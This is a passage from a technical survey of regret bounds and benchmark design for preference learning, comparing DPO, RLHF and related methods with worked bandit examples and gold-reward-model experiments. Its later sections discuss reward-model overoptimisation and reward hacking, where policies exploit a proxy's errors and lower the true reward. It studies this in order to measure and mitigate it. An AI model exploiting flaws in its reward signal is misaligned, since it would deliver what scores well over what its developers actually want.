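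With a probability of at least 16%, the algorithm's regularised regret stays at 0.5 or more for about $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the algorithm allows for. That is about 11,000 rounds if $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10 and 240 million if it is 20. The earlier bounds also contain constants that grow exponentially in $r_{\max}/\beta$, and this example proves that better analysis can't remove them.

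A failure that affects 16% of runs is also easy to overlook. An experiment with five seeds would miss it 41% of the time. The paper also proves that a related way of choosing pairs fails on a second bandit with a probability of at least 1/64. If the probability is exactly 1/64, an experiment with 20 seeds would miss the failure 73% of the time.

The new algorithm in the same paper compares an action from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret bound grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the predicted slope on log-log axes is 0.52 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.67 for $\beta = 1$. A test of this bound should use several values of $\beta$.

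### Unknown dynamics and imperfect raters

Known dynamics are the easiest assumption to remove from a theorem, but the instance then has to meet other conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues' learner knows neither the transitions nor the reward. It starts with $N$ labelled pairs of runs and collects one more in each of $K$ rounds. To do so, it draws two combinations of reward and transitions that are plausible given the data, computes the best policy for each, and asks for a comparison of one run from each policy.

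The simulated rater has two parameters. One sets how consistently the rater follows its own reward weights. The other, $\lambda$, sets how close those weights are to the true ones, since the rater's weights equal the true weights plus normal noise with standard deviation $1/\lambda$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on simple regret is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of a run. The bound also shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows.

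The experiments used RiverSwim and MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over five runs per setting, regret fell when the learner had more initial pairs or a better rater. With 1,000 initial pairs, the algorithm had lower regret than two earlier algorithms. One of these, LPbRL, received no initial pairs because it cannot use them, so that comparison partly measures the value of extra data.

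All the trends go in the predicted direction, but the experiments don't test the rate. Agnihotri and colleagues don't fit a slope to the curves, and they ran an approximate version of the algorithm that replaces exact posterior samples with repeated fits to randomly reweighted data. The theorem also requires the optimal policy to have a positive probability of being in every state at every step. In RiverSwim, a swimmer who starts at the left end can't be at the right end one step later, so the condition fails unless runs can start anywhere. A direct test would draw the weights and transitions from the learner's priors and let runs start in any state.

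Such a test could also check whether the bound fails when $\lambda$ is small and $K$ is very large. If $\lambda$ is finite, the rater's weights are slightly wrong, and no number of comparisons can reveal the error. Regret should then level off above zero whenever the error changes the best policy, but the stated bound keeps falling towards zero as $K$ grows.

### From an exact gap to a win rate

Han and colleagues' theorem predicts how regret depends on which pairs the designer chooses to label. For DPO, it limits regularised regret to

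$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction of the policy's parameters, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its inverse on the directions that can be learned from the labels. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction affects the policy. The trace is therefore large if the pairs give little information about a direction that strongly affects the policy. The rate is $1/n$ because regularised regret grows with the square of the parameter error when that error is small, and the squared error falls as $1/n$.

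A lower bound of $\frac{\beta}{2n}$ times the same trace, averaged over possible true parameters, applies to any method of estimating the policy. In the simplest case, with two responses of equal reward, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, standard large-sample theory gives DPO an expected regularised regret of $0.5/n$. The trace is 1/4, so the lower bound's formula gives $0.125/n$, a quarter of DPO's regret.

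The theorem suggests choosing the pairs that minimise the trace. The exact rule requires the optimal policy's parameters, which no real learner has, so Han and colleagues also tested a version that uses the reference policy's parameters. The two versions had nearly identical regret in the tabular test and similar regret in the linear test. Han and colleagues prove that the practical version works well if the reference policy is close enough to the optimal one. In the linear setting, the distance between the two policies' parameters is the length of $\eta$ divided by $\beta$, so weakening the penalty could make them too far apart for the guarantee to apply. A benchmark could test this by lowering $\beta$ in steps.

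In the linear test, the rule reduced the average gap by 4–44% compared with Dope, which aims to rank items correctly when it chooses pairs, and by 58–61% compared with ActiveDPO. ActiveDPO normally updates its choices as labels arrive, but here it had to choose all pairs in one batch, so the 58–61% figure may overstate the rule's advantage.

These tests show that the rule derived from the theorem works when the assumptions hold. They compare rules at each number of labels but don't measure a growth rate. A stricter test would check that $n$ times the gap approaches a constant, and that the constants for different rules are proportional to the rules' traces.

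With real language models, the assumptions hold only approximately and the measure of success is weaker. In the film-review test, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large with DPO and scored its reviews with the sentiment classifier. In one task, they chose 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts with two responses each. In a second, they chose one pair from eight responses for each of 175 prompts. In both, their rule led to higher classifier scores at a given distance from the reference policy than taking the first 175 comparisons or an arbitrary pair of responses, a baseline that is much easier to beat than Dope.

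The last test, mentioned earlier, used the Anthropic-HH dataset and a model with 2.8 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 judging win rates. The rule selected 80,400 of the 160,800 labelled pairs in one experiment and 96,480 in another. At three levels of randomness in the responses, the resulting models had higher win rates than models trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. Two unrelated selections of half the pool would share about half their pairs, so even a very good rule could make only a limited difference. The win rates are consistent with the theorem, but without a known true reward they can't confirm the $1/n$ rate or the role of the trace.

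## Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Real preference data usually violates at least one assumption behind a regret bound. A synthetic benchmark can measure how much such a violation affects regret. The designer starts from an instance that satisfies every assumption, violates one of them by a measured amount, and plots regret against the size of the violation.

Each assumption needs its own measure of how badly it is broken. For a model class, it can be the distance between the true reward and the closest reward the class can represent. For coverage, it can be the share of pairs that include a given action. For labels, it can be the difference between the actual label probabilities and those of the Bradley–Terry model.

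When the size of the change is zero, regret should approach zero as the number of labels grows, and if it doesn't, something else is wrong. For larger changes, the designer can again fit the learner to exact label probabilities, so that any remaining regret comes from the changed assumption rather than a shortage of data. Coverage is an exception, because rarely compared actions cause problems mainly when labels are limited.

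### Model classes that exclude the truth

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO on the penalised objective, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. RLHF chooses its reward model from a reward class and its policy from a policy class, while DPO uses only the policy class. How the two methods compare depends on whether the reward class excludes the true reward function and whether the policy class excludes the optimal policy.

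| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the penalised optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class excludes it** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either method can win |

Their example for the lower left cell has three actions, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. The features of C are the average of those of A and B, so under every policy in the class the log-probability of C is the average of the other two. A policy in the class therefore can't make C unlikely without also making A or B unlikely. The penalised optimum makes A and B equally likely and C less likely, so it lies outside the class.

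RLHF learns the rewards exactly and then searches the policy class. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy in that class almost always picks A or, equally well, almost always picks B. Its penalised value is 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the unrestricted optimum.

DPO never gets that far. Suppose the data compares all pairs equally often, and let $x$ be the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. The labels for A against C push $x$ up, and the labels for B against C push it down by the same amount. The labels for A against B are evenly split, which favours $x = 0$. The whole loss is

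$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\beta x) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta x) - \log\sigma(\beta x/2) - \log\sigma(-\beta x/2),$$

and it is smallest at $x = 0$. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, with a value of 0.67. The size of the reward doesn't appear in the loss, so the result is the same however much better A and B are than C, and for every $\beta$.

Setting the reward of C to $1-\varepsilon$ turns the example into a curve. The policy class can represent the true reward only if $\varepsilon = 0$. The table gives DPO's regularised regret with $\beta = 0.1$ and splits it into the regret of the best policy in the class and the rest, which a better method could avoid.

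| $\varepsilon$ | DPO's regularised regret | Due to the policy class | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Up to $\varepsilon = 3\beta$, the reference policy is the best one in the class, so RLHF can't do better than DPO. A single test at $\varepsilon = 1$ would miss this threshold.

Restricting the reward model instead of the policy reverses the result. A reward model that must rate C as the average of A and B learns a constant reward, for the same reason that DPO stayed at $x = 0$. RLHF then returns the reference policy, with a regret of 0.29, while DPO reaches the optimum.

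If the same restriction applies to both, the two methods minimise the same loss over the same set of rewards and return the same policy. Online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons from the current policy, can do better in that case. Shi, Song and colleagues give an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$ and a limit of 4 on the size of $x$. Ordinary DPO reaches a penalised value of about 15.6, and online DPO reaches about 20.3. As the policy moves towards A, it generates fewer of the comparisons between B and C that were pulling it towards B. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the pulls towards A and B stay balanced, and even a more elaborate sampling scheme leaves DPO at the reference policy.

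They also checked the four cases with GPT-2-large, using another model's score as the true reward. Freezing half of the policy network's blocks favoured RLHF, and freezing most of the reward model favoured online DPO. With both restricted, online DPO did better. The direction of these results fits the theory, but they ran only three seeds, and each network was either restricted or not, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect grows as the restriction tightens.

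### Why earlier bounds favour DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reached a different verdict for rewards outside the reward class. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their bounds on plain regret are

$$\text{RLHF: } \beta D + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \beta D + \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \beta D'.$$

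Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy features. $D$ is the KL divergence from the best plain policy to the reference policy, and $D'$ is the divergence from the best policy in the class to the penalised optimum. The constant $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ measures how badly the best linear reward fits the true one.

More labels don't reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, so RLHF's bound levels off above zero. Both of DPO's extra terms contain $\beta$, which the learner can lower as data accumulates. The middle term grows as $\beta$ shrinks, so the learner can't lower it too fast, and the best choice is proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO's regret can still fall towards zero when the reward is not realizable.

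The analysis in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* assumes that the policy class contains the penalised optimum even when the reward class excludes the true reward. The three-action example doesn't meet this assumption, so it doesn't contradict the paper's results, even though DPO returns the reference policy there for every $\beta$ and so its plain regret stays at 1/3.

This assumption also constrains the true reward. The penalised optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If it is log-linear for two different values of $\beta$, subtracting one logarithm from the other shows that the true reward must be linear in the policy features, up to a constant for each prompt. The policy features are then richer than the reward features. This case is the upper right cell of the table, where Shi, Song and colleagues also find that DPO wins.

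The two papers also use different kinds of regret. With plain regret, $\beta$ is only a training setting that the learner may tune, but with regularised regret it is part of the objective, so changing it would change the problem.

### When the choice of pairs decides the answer

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that the three-action example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward. They keep the same policy class and uniform reference policy but give A, B and C rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The data includes every pair, but most comparisons are between A and C. DPO then favours A over B, although B is the best action, and its policy earns less reward than the reference policy.

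Fitting the labels for A against C requires raising the probability of A relative to C. A policy in this class can do so only by also lowering the probability of B. If the data contains enough of these labels, they outweigh the ones that favour B.

Suppose we vary the share of comparisons that are between A and C, splitting the rest equally between the other two pairs, with $\beta = 1$ and unlimited labels. The average reward of DPO's policy is 2.17 when all three pairs are equally common. It falls to 2, the reference policy's average reward, when the share reaches 65%, and approaches 1.85 as the share approaches 100%. The best penalised policy in the class has an average reward of 2.42 whatever the share.

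Neither change alone causes this failure. With an unrestricted policy class, unlimited labels reveal the rewards even if one pair dominates the data. With the restricted class and an equal share of the data for each pair, DPO improves on the reference policy. Changing one assumption at a time would therefore miss the failure, so a designer should also test two changes together.

### Actions that the data rarely compares

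Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested coverage with three arms in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. The rewards were random, with averages of 1, 1.5 and 1, so the second arm was best. The arms in the dataset were drawn with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03.

The best arm appears in almost every pair, but a preference label only contains information about the difference between two arms. If the two arms in each pair are drawn independently, 87% of the pairs compare an arm with itself. A dataset of 100 pairs then has about seven comparisons of the best arm with the first arm and six with the third. The best arm wins roughly 60% of these comparisons, so the chance that at least one inferior arm wins more than half of its comparisons is about 40%.

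DPO treats a reward estimate based on six labels like one based on thousands. With a weak penalty, it moves to whichever arm has the highest estimate, and that may be an inferior arm with a few lucky wins. Theorists describe the risk with a concentrability coefficient, which for a policy $\pi$ and a data distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is

$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}.$$

The coefficient is $1/0.93$, or about 1.1, for the policy that always picks the best arm, and 33 for the one that always picks the third arm. DPO's guarantees depend on the largest coefficient over all policies, because an error on any arm can lead the learner to pick that arm. The guarantees of cautious methods depend only on the coefficient of the policy they should match.

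Barla and colleagues compare DPO with two cautious methods. One, χ²PO, adds a penalty that rises steeply when the policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely picks. The other, their own PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and gives an action a high probability only if all of them favour it. Both did better than DPO when the reference policy was the same as the data distribution.

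They then changed the reference policy to (0.00025, 0.00025, 0.9995) and kept the data distribution the same. PEPO still found the best arm, but χ²PO did not. χ²PO uses the reference policy to measure how well the data covers an action. The best arm made up most of the data, but its reference probability was tiny, so χ²PO treated its high estimated reward as unreliable. It treated the third arm's estimate as reliable, even though that arm was rare in the data.

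In a version without a KL penalty, Barla and colleagues used a penalty of 40 times the policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy. With the usual definition of that divergence, always picking the best arm under the mismatched reference policy incurs a penalty of about 160,000 and gains only 0.5 in reward, so no number of labels could change the outcome. Their two reference policies are extremes, and a designer could mix them in different proportions to find where χ²PO begins to fail.

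In the earlier example with a skewed reference policy, the penalised optimum mostly picked an inferior response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the optimum prefers the worse of two responses if

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} < -\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

With two responses, a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the KL-regularized optimum picks the worse response more often than the better one when the reference probability of the better response is below 0.27. If that probability is 0.1, the optimum picks the better response only 23% of the time and has a plain regret of 0.77.

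Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent at this threshold. This claim seems too strong for Bradley–Terry labels. With unlimited labels and an unrestricted policy class, DPO's loss is still smallest at the penalised optimum, so both methods have zero regularised regret on either side of the threshold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends up preferring the worse response there. The threshold is therefore more useful as a warning about unregularised regret.

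### Labels from the wrong rule

In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) tested DPO on error-free labels, which don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. They used a three-armed bandit with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and 10,000 pairs. DPO converged to a biased policy with regularised regret above zero, while their method, ShiQ, and a rival, CoPG, reached the optimum.

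With error-free labels, as noted earlier, DPO's estimated reward differences keep growing during training. In the limit, its policy always picks the best arm.

A designer can approach this case gradually by raising $\kappa$, which multiplies the reward difference in the B-Pref teacher, from 1 (the Bradley–Terry model) towards infinity (error-free labels). With unlimited labels, DPO learns $\kappa$ times the true reward. The table shows the consequences for $\beta = 1$.

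| Labels | Probability of the best arm | Regularised regret | Plain regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 1$ | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 |
| $\kappa = 2$ | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| $\kappa = 4$ | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Error-free | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The two kinds of regret move in opposite directions. DPO with error-free labels has zero plain regret, but its regularised regret is higher than the reference policy's 0.17, so by that measure it does worse than no training. Reporting only one of the two could make the same experiment look like a failure or a success.

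The comparison with ShiQ and CoPG doesn't isolate the effect of the label rule either, because both methods learned from the rewards themselves rather than from preference labels. The right control is DPO trained on Bradley–Terry labels for the same pairs. Clavier and colleagues show that DPO can fail with error-free labels, but not that ShiQ learns better from preferences.

Labels can also come from several sources that are wrong in different ways. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where, in each of $K$ rounds, $M$ sources label the same pair of runs. Each source's total error is the difference between its label probability and the ideal one, summed over all rounds, and it is at most $\omega$. A source that is off by one percentage point in each of 10,000 rounds has a total error of 100.

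The paper defines regret as the shortfall in the probability of beating a fixed reference policy, summed over rounds. It presents an algorithm whose regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Adding sources reduces random error but not $\omega$, because all the sources may be wrong in the same direction.

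An algorithm that pools the labels can do much worse, with regret on the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$ up to a maximum of $K$. Its confidence intervals account for random noise but not for bias, so they can exclude the true preferences. When that happens, the algorithm keeps choosing bad policies. With $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, four sources, $\omega = 20$ and all constants set to 1, the formulas give a regret of 70 for the careful algorithm and 2,000 for pooling.

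A benchmark could test this by raising $\omega$ at several values of $K$. As $K$ increases, the slope of regret against $\omega$ should stay bounded for the careful algorithm but may grow with $\sqrt{K}$ for pooling. The designer would have to place the errors where they increase regret the most, because errors in random directions partly cancel.

### How the choice of instance can favour a method

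A single instance can prove that a method can fail and show how much it loses there, but the loss may be tiny. Shi, Song and colleagues reuse the actions A, B and C to prove that RLHF can lose to DPO even with the richer reward class. They allow only policies that favour A over B by a factor of at least $e^{20}$. DPO wins, but the penalised values of the two policies are both about 0.890 and differ by only 0.000005.

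An instance can also make a method win for reasons unrelated to learning. In another of their constructions, RLHF's reward class contains a single function, which rates A above C and C above B, although A and B are actually equally good and C is worst. RLHF has nothing to learn and its reward is wrong, yet it beats DPO by 0.729 to 0.667 because favouring A happens to reduce the use of C. This proves that RLHF can win, but it would be a misleading benchmark.

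More realistic instances can favour a method too. Shi, Song and colleagues also study a task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and they fit the reward model with a procedure that exploits this sparsity. The error of the estimated reward is then on the order of $k \log d/n$ for RLHF and $d/n$ for DPO. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, RLHF's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO can't benefit in the same way because its policy also has to account for how the reference policy will continue a response, which involves many more features. RLHF's advantage would disappear if the reward used all the features.

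Each of these choices is reasonable for a proof, and the paper gives examples in both directions. The risk is greater when researchers design an instance to demonstrate their own method. For example, the mismatched reference policy in the coverage test is the situation PEPO was built for.

Drawing instances at random limits this freedom. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, suppose the designer keeps the rewards and draws the three pairs' shares of the comparisons uniformly from all possible combinations. With unlimited labels, DPO ends up worse than the reference policy in about 13% of draws. This figure depends as much on how the shares are drawn as on DPO, since the failure never happens if no pair can make up more than 60% of the comparisons.

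Publishing the whole range is therefore better. In this example, a designer would plot DPO's return against the share of comparisons between A and C and mark the 65% threshold. Readers who know their own data can then find the part of the curve that applies to them. For changes with many dimensions, a designer can fix the generator before running any method, then report how often each method fails, how large the losses are and which instances are worst.

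These results don't show how often failures occur in practice, because nobody knows how often real problems resemble each instance. But a designer can measure some properties of real data, such as how often a preference dataset compares particular kinds of responses, and draw synthetic instances with similar proportions.

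## Language models: a reward model as the ground truth

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model can produce $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens, far too many to score. Benchmarks at this scale use a large trained reward model, called the gold reward model, as the true reward function. It labels the training pairs and scores the finished policy, as a table of rewards does in a bandit. Scoring any one response is easy, but nobody can search all of them for the best one, so the optimal value and therefore the regret are unknown.

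The closed-form optimum for the penalised objective doesn't help, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. Even finding the string with the highest gold-model score might be of little use. A gold model is a neural network fitted to ordinary text, so that string could be gibberish unlike anything in the model's training data.

### What to report instead of regret

The simplest substitute for regret is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. It ranks methods in the same order, but it doesn't show how much improvement was still possible.

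A second option is to plot gold reward against the KL distance from the reference policy. The distance is easy to compute for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reference policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If the samples practically never repeat, the distance is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence is 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$. Each further unit requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

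A third option is to measure the shortfall from the best policy found. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 existing reward models and scored the results with another reward model, ArmoRM. They wanted to know how much is lost by choosing the most accurate reward model. Their "regret" is $100\,(R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}})/R_{\text{best}}$, where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain from any of the 13 and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain from the chosen one. If the best gain is 0.5 and the chosen model's gain is 0.4, the regret is 20%.

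*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines regret against any comparator policy with a high true reward. A natural comparator is a policy trained directly on the true reward, but it isn't necessarily the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can stall for an arbitrarily long time if the starting policy is much more likely to give a mediocre response than the best one. In their example, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and then barely changes. Training on a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 leads to the best response sooner.

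### Fixed pools of responses

A designer can still compute an exact optimum by sampling a fixed pool of responses for each prompt and letting policies choose only from that pool. Each prompt is then a bandit whose arms are real responses, so the designer can compute both the plain and the penalised optimum as before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) built such a pool of 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts, about a million in all. They treated the reference policy as uniform over each pool, which let them compute the gold reward and KL distance of any reweighted policy exactly. They report gains, but a benchmark designer could compute the regret from the same scores.

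A pool contains only responses that the reference policy generated. A policy trained with PPO or DPO generates responses that are nearly all outside the pool, so a pool can only test methods that select or reweight existing responses. The pool may also lack the strange responses that a policy learns to produce by exploiting errors in a reward model.

The optimum also depends on the size of the pool. If gold rewards were normally distributed, the best of 8,192 responses would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and doubling the pool would add another 0.17. A response can therefore have zero regret within its pool even if better responses exist outside it.

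A pool can also consist of types of response. In *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026), a language model summarised 30 Wikipedia articles for three audiences at two lengths, giving six arms. A second copy of the model, told to act as a humanities student who likes longer summaries, judged every pair 30 times for each article. During learning, each comparison returns one of these stored judgments at random. The long summary for humanities students is the known best arm, and an arm's regret on an article is the probability that the best arm beats it, minus one half. Regret is negative on any article where the other arm beats the best arm more often than it loses.

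The unknown constant in each prompt's rewards starts to matter when someone selects the best 30% of responses from a pool that spans several prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this kind of selection on 378 prompts whose responses people had rated from 0 to 4. Random selection gave an average rating of 2.83, and six reward models reached 3.20 to 3.33. Sorting by the ratings themselves gave 3.73, the highest possible average. Each rating came from one person, so 3.73 is the exact optimum for those ratings and not for true quality.

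### The 2022 experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the gold-model procedure to study overoptimisation, in which further training on a learned reward lowers the true reward. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They also tried sampling the labels, but the results were noisier.

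They fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. A reward model fitted to gold labels is called a proxy. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked its gold reward. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

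$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises and $\beta$ how strongly it bends down. Both vary by method and proxy. The reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL distance of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It falls back to zero at a distance of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-$n$ experiments therefore usually reach their compute limit long before the policy becomes worse than the reference.

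Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. The PPO formula is probably wrong near the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their curves bent down less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

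Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, the gold reward would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

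Optimising against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as optimisation gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a model small enough to solve exactly. When the proxy scored rare, poor outputs too highly, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error was on an already common output, even a tightly limited search ended with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87.

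KL distance is a poor measure for comparing training methods. PPO moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the gold reward nor the proxy reward. Plotting gold reward against proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance.

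Coste and colleagues repeated the procedure with public models and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. To counter overoptimisation, they fitted five proxies and used the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. With best-of-$n$, this prevented any visible overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples. PPO also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

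### How the best gain grows with data

The 2022 formulas do not include the number of comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on it. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in September 2026. They start with a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. If the learner has $M$ comparisons and may move a KL distance of at most $K$, they prove that

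$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ follows from an inequality for KL divergence, which bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ compared responses that suit the prompt. The largest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

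They also construct a dataset by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair. When both budgets are large, its gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of this limit. This holds for both error-free and Bradley–Terry labels, although the dataset may need to be much larger to reach that factor when labels are noisy.

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts. These formed 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on datasets of increasing size, starting with 600 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached on the test pools.

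For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-$n$, they fitted four curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to ten dataset sizes:

| $f(M)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. If the gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ exactly, a curve in $\log M$ would still have an $R^2$ of 0.998 over this range. Statistical tests on individual prompts favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but showed no clear difference for the smallest.

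Under either form, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. If $a$ were zero, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by 40%, and going from 300,000 to 3 million would raise it by a further 9%.

For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues sampled Bradley–Terry labels from the gold rewards, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones. The square-root-logarithmic curve still fitted well, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ now fitted very slightly better. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more data before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

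The results also held when they replaced best-of-$n$ with the penalised optimum for the proxy's scores, computed exactly on each pool. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not train any policy with reinforcement learning.

In both sets of formulas, the gain at first grows as $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The 2022 formulas describe optimization against one proxy, so the gain peaks and then declines. The 2026 formula is an upper bound on what any policy could gain from the data, so it levels off and never falls. It also suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, although $p$ is unknown in practice. Ten times as much data would raise that budget by only 2.3.

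Two features of the experiment limit the conclusions. The datasets grew by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the curve shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best $n$ for each proxy using the gold reward, which a learner with human labels couldn't do.

### Simulated feedback from a much larger model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of collecting labels using simulated feedback. The simulator is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores two responses and samples a choice between them from the Bradley–Terry model. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the training set has 200,000 prompts.

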